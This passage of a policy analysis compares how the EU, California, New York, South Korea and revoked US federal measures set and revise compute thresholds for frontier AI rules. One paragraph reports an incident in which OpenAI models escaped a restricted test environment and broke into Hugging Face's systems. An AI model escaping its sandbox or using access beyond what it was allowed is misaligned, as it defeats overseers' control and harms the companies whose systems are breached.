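The package also tightened the Act in one respect, by widening its list of banned practices. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may sell or use AI systems for making child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers the sale of systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. The package's preamble cites the Act's requirement to keep the list under review. But the AI Act Service Desk's account of the Commission's original proposal does not list the ban, so the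 Parliament or the Council probably added it. The spread of "nudification" apps is a likelier cause than the review requirement.

### Reviews of the EU's duties and its code of practice

The threshold determines who has the extra duties, and only the Parliament and the Council can change those duties. Article 112 requires the Commission to review the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that, and to propose amendments if necessary. It also requires yearly reviews of the banned practices and the high-risk uses, and the Commission itself can amend the list of high-risk uses.

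Unlike Article 51(3), these reviews have set dates, but the Commission has already missed at least one deadline in the same law. Simmons & Simmons reported that the Commission was late with its guidance for companies on classifying high-risk systems, which was due by early February 2026. A review every four years is also slow for this technology. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run grows fivefold each year, and at that rate it would grow 625-fold between reviews.

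Much of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice, which experts drafted with companies and others. The Commission published it in July 2025. A developer can show that it meets its duties by following the code or in some other way. Under the Act, the AI Office must encourage revisions of the code "as appropriate". A stricter code could tighten the rules in practice without a new law, but companies could decline to sign it.

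The Digital Omnibus removed one way of giving the code more weight, which was the Commission's power under the original Article 56(6) to formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. The new text requires the Commission to publish an assessment of whether the code is adequate. The Commission can still impose common rules of its own if it finds a code inadequate, but it endorsed the current code.

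The Commission can adjust parts of the Act by itself, but not the part that critics attacked most in 2026, its treatment of testing before a model's release. In July that year, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The case fell into a grey area because the Act generally exempts pre-release testing, according to the New York Times report that Uuk summarises. An amendment would close that gap, but changing the compute threshold would not. In late September the Commission had not yet decided whether to strengthen its AI rules. It has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their incidents.

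### California: advice every year

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish information about their frontier models and report serious safety incidents, and it requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Three definitions, which the California Department of Technology's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* reproduces, determine who is covered:

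- a "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning;
- a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or started to;
- a "large frontier developer" is one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature whether and how to update these definitions. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* gives the aim as covering models "at the frontier" and "well-resourced" developers. That suggests a compute threshold that rises as the largest training runs grow, so updates would keep restricting the scope to the leaders. The clause doesn't require the department to consider whether developers' duties should become stricter.

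The department must consult academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies. It must also prefer definitions that are simple, that a company can apply before it starts training, and that outsiders can verify. Training compute meets all three criteria fairly well, while capability tests do badly on the second because they require a trained model. The criteria therefore make the department more likely to recommend a new compute threshold than a different measure.

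The department must also consider thresholds in international standards and federal rules. If a federal law or regulation defines the same thing, the department must align its recommendation with that definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. A federal definition could lead California to raise or lower its threshold, though the Legislature could ignore the department's advice. The two federal thresholds that California might have copied were gone before SB 53 passed.

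Federal politics could also affect the law more directly. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres, according to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarised. A federal frontier AI law may now be more likely, but the president could veto it.

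The procedure is on schedule so far. The department collected comments on each of the three definitions through an online form and said it would review only comments received before June 2026. It may publish them with their senders' names. California's register of agency reports, under *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists a report due every January through 2039, with no end date. In August 2026, the register showed none filed.

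Even if the Legislature acts on the first report during 2027, an ordinary bill would not take effect until January 2028. The law would then be two years old, and if the largest training runs grow fivefold each year, they would be 25 times bigger than when it took effect. The Legislature does not have to vote on the recommendations or even hold a hearing. If it does nothing, the definitions will stay the same and more developers will meet them.

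### How California's updating power shrank

SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, had a much stronger updating clause. It would have required a state agency to update its compute thresholds by regulation every year from 2027, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. The agency could not have changed the cost tests, which limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train or $10 million to fine-tune. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that any framework for regulating AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". SB 1047 had a procedure for doing that, and SB 53, which he later signed, has a weaker one.

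The July 2025 draft of SB 53 fell between the two. It would have let the state's Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation every year, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). If the Attorney General did nothing, the threshold would have stayed at 10^26 operations. The Attorney General could not have extended the law to poorer developers or to those well behind the frontier. If such developers seemed to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General would have had to send the Legislature a proposal and wait for a new law.

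That limit is the reverse of an anti-backsliding rule, because the Attorney General could have narrowed the law alone but would have needed the Legislature's consent to widen it beyond the leading companies. The sponsors may have wanted to reassure start-ups, a sensitive subject in the debate over SB 1047. The limit would also have slowed the state's response if a small developer built a dangerous model cheaply.

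The final law keeps the draft's criteria almost word for word, but they now guide a report instead of a regulation. The Legislature also dropped the committee's proposal to require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2030, a start date meant to give the auditing industry time to grow.

### New York: an office that can consider new duties

New York's RAISE Act covers much the same companies as California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to amend it, and the amendments followed in March 2026. The original text covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. The amended text instead uses California's test of $500 million in revenue, which leaves out a well-funded start-up with few customers. Lawmakers therefore narrowed the law's scope before its duties were due to start in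 January 2027.

The amendments also created an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. From 2028 the office must report every year. It may use these reports to recommend changes to the law, but, as in California, the legislature does not have to act on them.

The amended Act goes further than SB 53 by empowering the office to consider additional reporting and publication requirements. This gives New York a possible way to make developers' duties stricter, whereas California's procedure deals only with scope. But the office does not have to add any requirements, and it can consider only those about disclosure, so it could perhaps require more detailed incident reports but not safety tests or a delay in releasing a model. A developer might also challenge a new requirement by arguing that the Act lets the office consider requirements but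 not impose them.

An office that supervises the companies all year will probably know more about them than a technology department that writes one report. The office's first report is more than a year away, so it has no record to judge yet.

### South Korea: a number set by decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of AI systems trained with more than a certain amount of compute to identify and reduce risks and to monitor safety incidents. A presidential decree sets that amount, so the government can change it without a vote in the National Assembly.

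The first decree set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and added conditions about how advanced a system is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety or rights. A system has to meet all of these requirements, so the law can cover fewer systems than the compute threshold alone would. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

This is the simplest of the four procedures and potentially the fastest, but also the least structured. The Act sets no date for a review and does not say whether the threshold should follow the most advanced models or a fixed level of danger. If the government does nothing, the decree stays in force. The Assembly kept control of the metric by specifying training compute in the Act, so the government would need a new law to change the metric if compute stopped tracking capability.

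### Two federal thresholds that did not last

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report very large training runs and safety test results to the government. It directed the Commerce Department to define which models and computing clusters had to be reported, and to update the definition "as needed on a regular basis". Until the department issued its definition, the reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

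The order's default was therefore useful, because a missing definition did not delay the duty to report. In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation that would have required quarterly reports. The proposal kept the 10^26 threshold for models but would have counted only clusters with network connections above 300 gigabits a second, up from 100 in the order. The department had not finished the regulation when President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

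The chip-export rule of January 2025 also used the threshold of 10^26 operations. Besides limiting exports of AI chips to most countries, it required a licence to export the weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, of closed models trained with more operations than that. It exempted models whose weights anyone could download. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best of those, since there is little point in guarding a model weaker than one available free. This second exemption would have updated the rule automatically, but only by loosening it. As open models improved, more closed models would have become exempt without any decision by officials.

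In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Congress had not set either measure's threshold in law, so a new administration could remove both measures without a vote.

California, New York and South Korea all use a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations in their AI laws. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, had applied the same threshold only until officials worked out a better one.

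### Legislature or agency

Supporters of legislative control argue that elected legislators should vote openly on thresholds because setting one is a political choice. A threshold determines which companies face duties and fines, and how much risk the public accepts from the rest. The American computer export limits support their argument, since presidents repeatedly raised them on thin evidence.

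The other main argument is predictability, because a developer commits money to a large training run months before it finishes and wants to know which rules will apply. Bertuzzi describes the EU threshold as an early test of how adaptability fits with legal predictability. But the argument is weaker than it looks. An agency can announce a change well ahead or exempt models already in training, and a legislature can surprise companies too. The Digital Omnibus, for example, changed the date of the high-risk rules less than a week before they were due to apply, penalising companies that had prepared on time.

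The main argument for delegation is speed. After the Commission adopts a new number, companies and officials wait three to six months. In California they would normally wait a year after the department's report, and the number would change only if the Legislature passed a bill. Specialised staff are also better placed than most legislators to judge whether reasoning or distillation has made a number misleading.

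The EU's record fits this argument poorly. The Commission has had its delegated power for 28 months and has not used it, although governments and experts have asked it to. Legislators, using a slower procedure, made 43 other changes to the same Act in a little over eight months. Delegation allows an agency to act quickly but does not give it a reason to do so. The Commission may also have been wise to wait, because there is evidence for both raising and lowering the number, and either change would have drawn objections.

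The EU combines the two approaches, because elected bodies can block a change without having to approve every one. Its main defect is that it sets no date for deciding on changes. California sets a date but doesn't require a decision. A law could require the agency to decide every year and publish its reasons, even when it leaves the threshold unchanged, and let the legislature block the result. SB 1047 came closest to this.

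The laws also differ in who supplies the evidence and who can force a decision. The EU has an independent scientific panel, but its formal alerts concern particular models, and Article 51(3) does not require the Commission to consult it about the compute threshold. California's evidence comes from whoever answers a public consultation, New York's will come from the office that supervises the companies, and South Korea's comes from within the government. A court could probably order California's or New York's agency to deliver an overdue report, but no court can make a legislature act on it. South Korea's statute sets no deadline for the government.

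The table includes the two withdrawn federal rules and the two California proposals that never became law.

| Law or proposal | What can change | Who decides | Clock | Direction | If nobody acts | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, threshold | Who is covered | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | "When necessary" | Open | 10^25 stays; drift | No change, despite a tentative plan for 2026 |
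| EU AI Act, duties | What developers must do | Parliament and Council | Full review by August 2029, then every four years | Open | Duties stay | Duties for systemic-risk models unchanged |
| California SB 53 | Who is covered | Legislature, on an agency's advice | Yearly reports from January 2027 | Follows the frontier | 10^26 and $500 million stay; drift | Consultation held; first report due |
| New York RAISE Act | Both | Legislature; the new office can consider more disclosure duties | Yearly reports from 2028 | Open, but the office's own power is to add duties | Law stays; drift | Narrowed in March 2026; duties start in January 2027 |
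| South Korea AI Basic Act | Who is covered | Government, by decree | None | Open | Decree stays; drift | First threshold set at 10^26 |
| Executive Order 14110 | Who had to report | Commerce Department | "As needed on a regular basis" | Open | 10^26 applied | Revoked January 2025 |
| US chip-export rule | Which model weights needed a licence | Automatic for closed models weaker than the best open one | Continuous | Looser | Scope shrank as open models improved | Withdrawn May 2025 |
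| California SB 1047 | Who was covered | State agency, with a board's approval | Yearly from 2027 | Open | 10^26 stayed | Vetoed September 2024 |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Who was covered | Attorney General | Yearly from 2027 | No widening beyond leading developers | 10^26 stayed | Replaced before passage |
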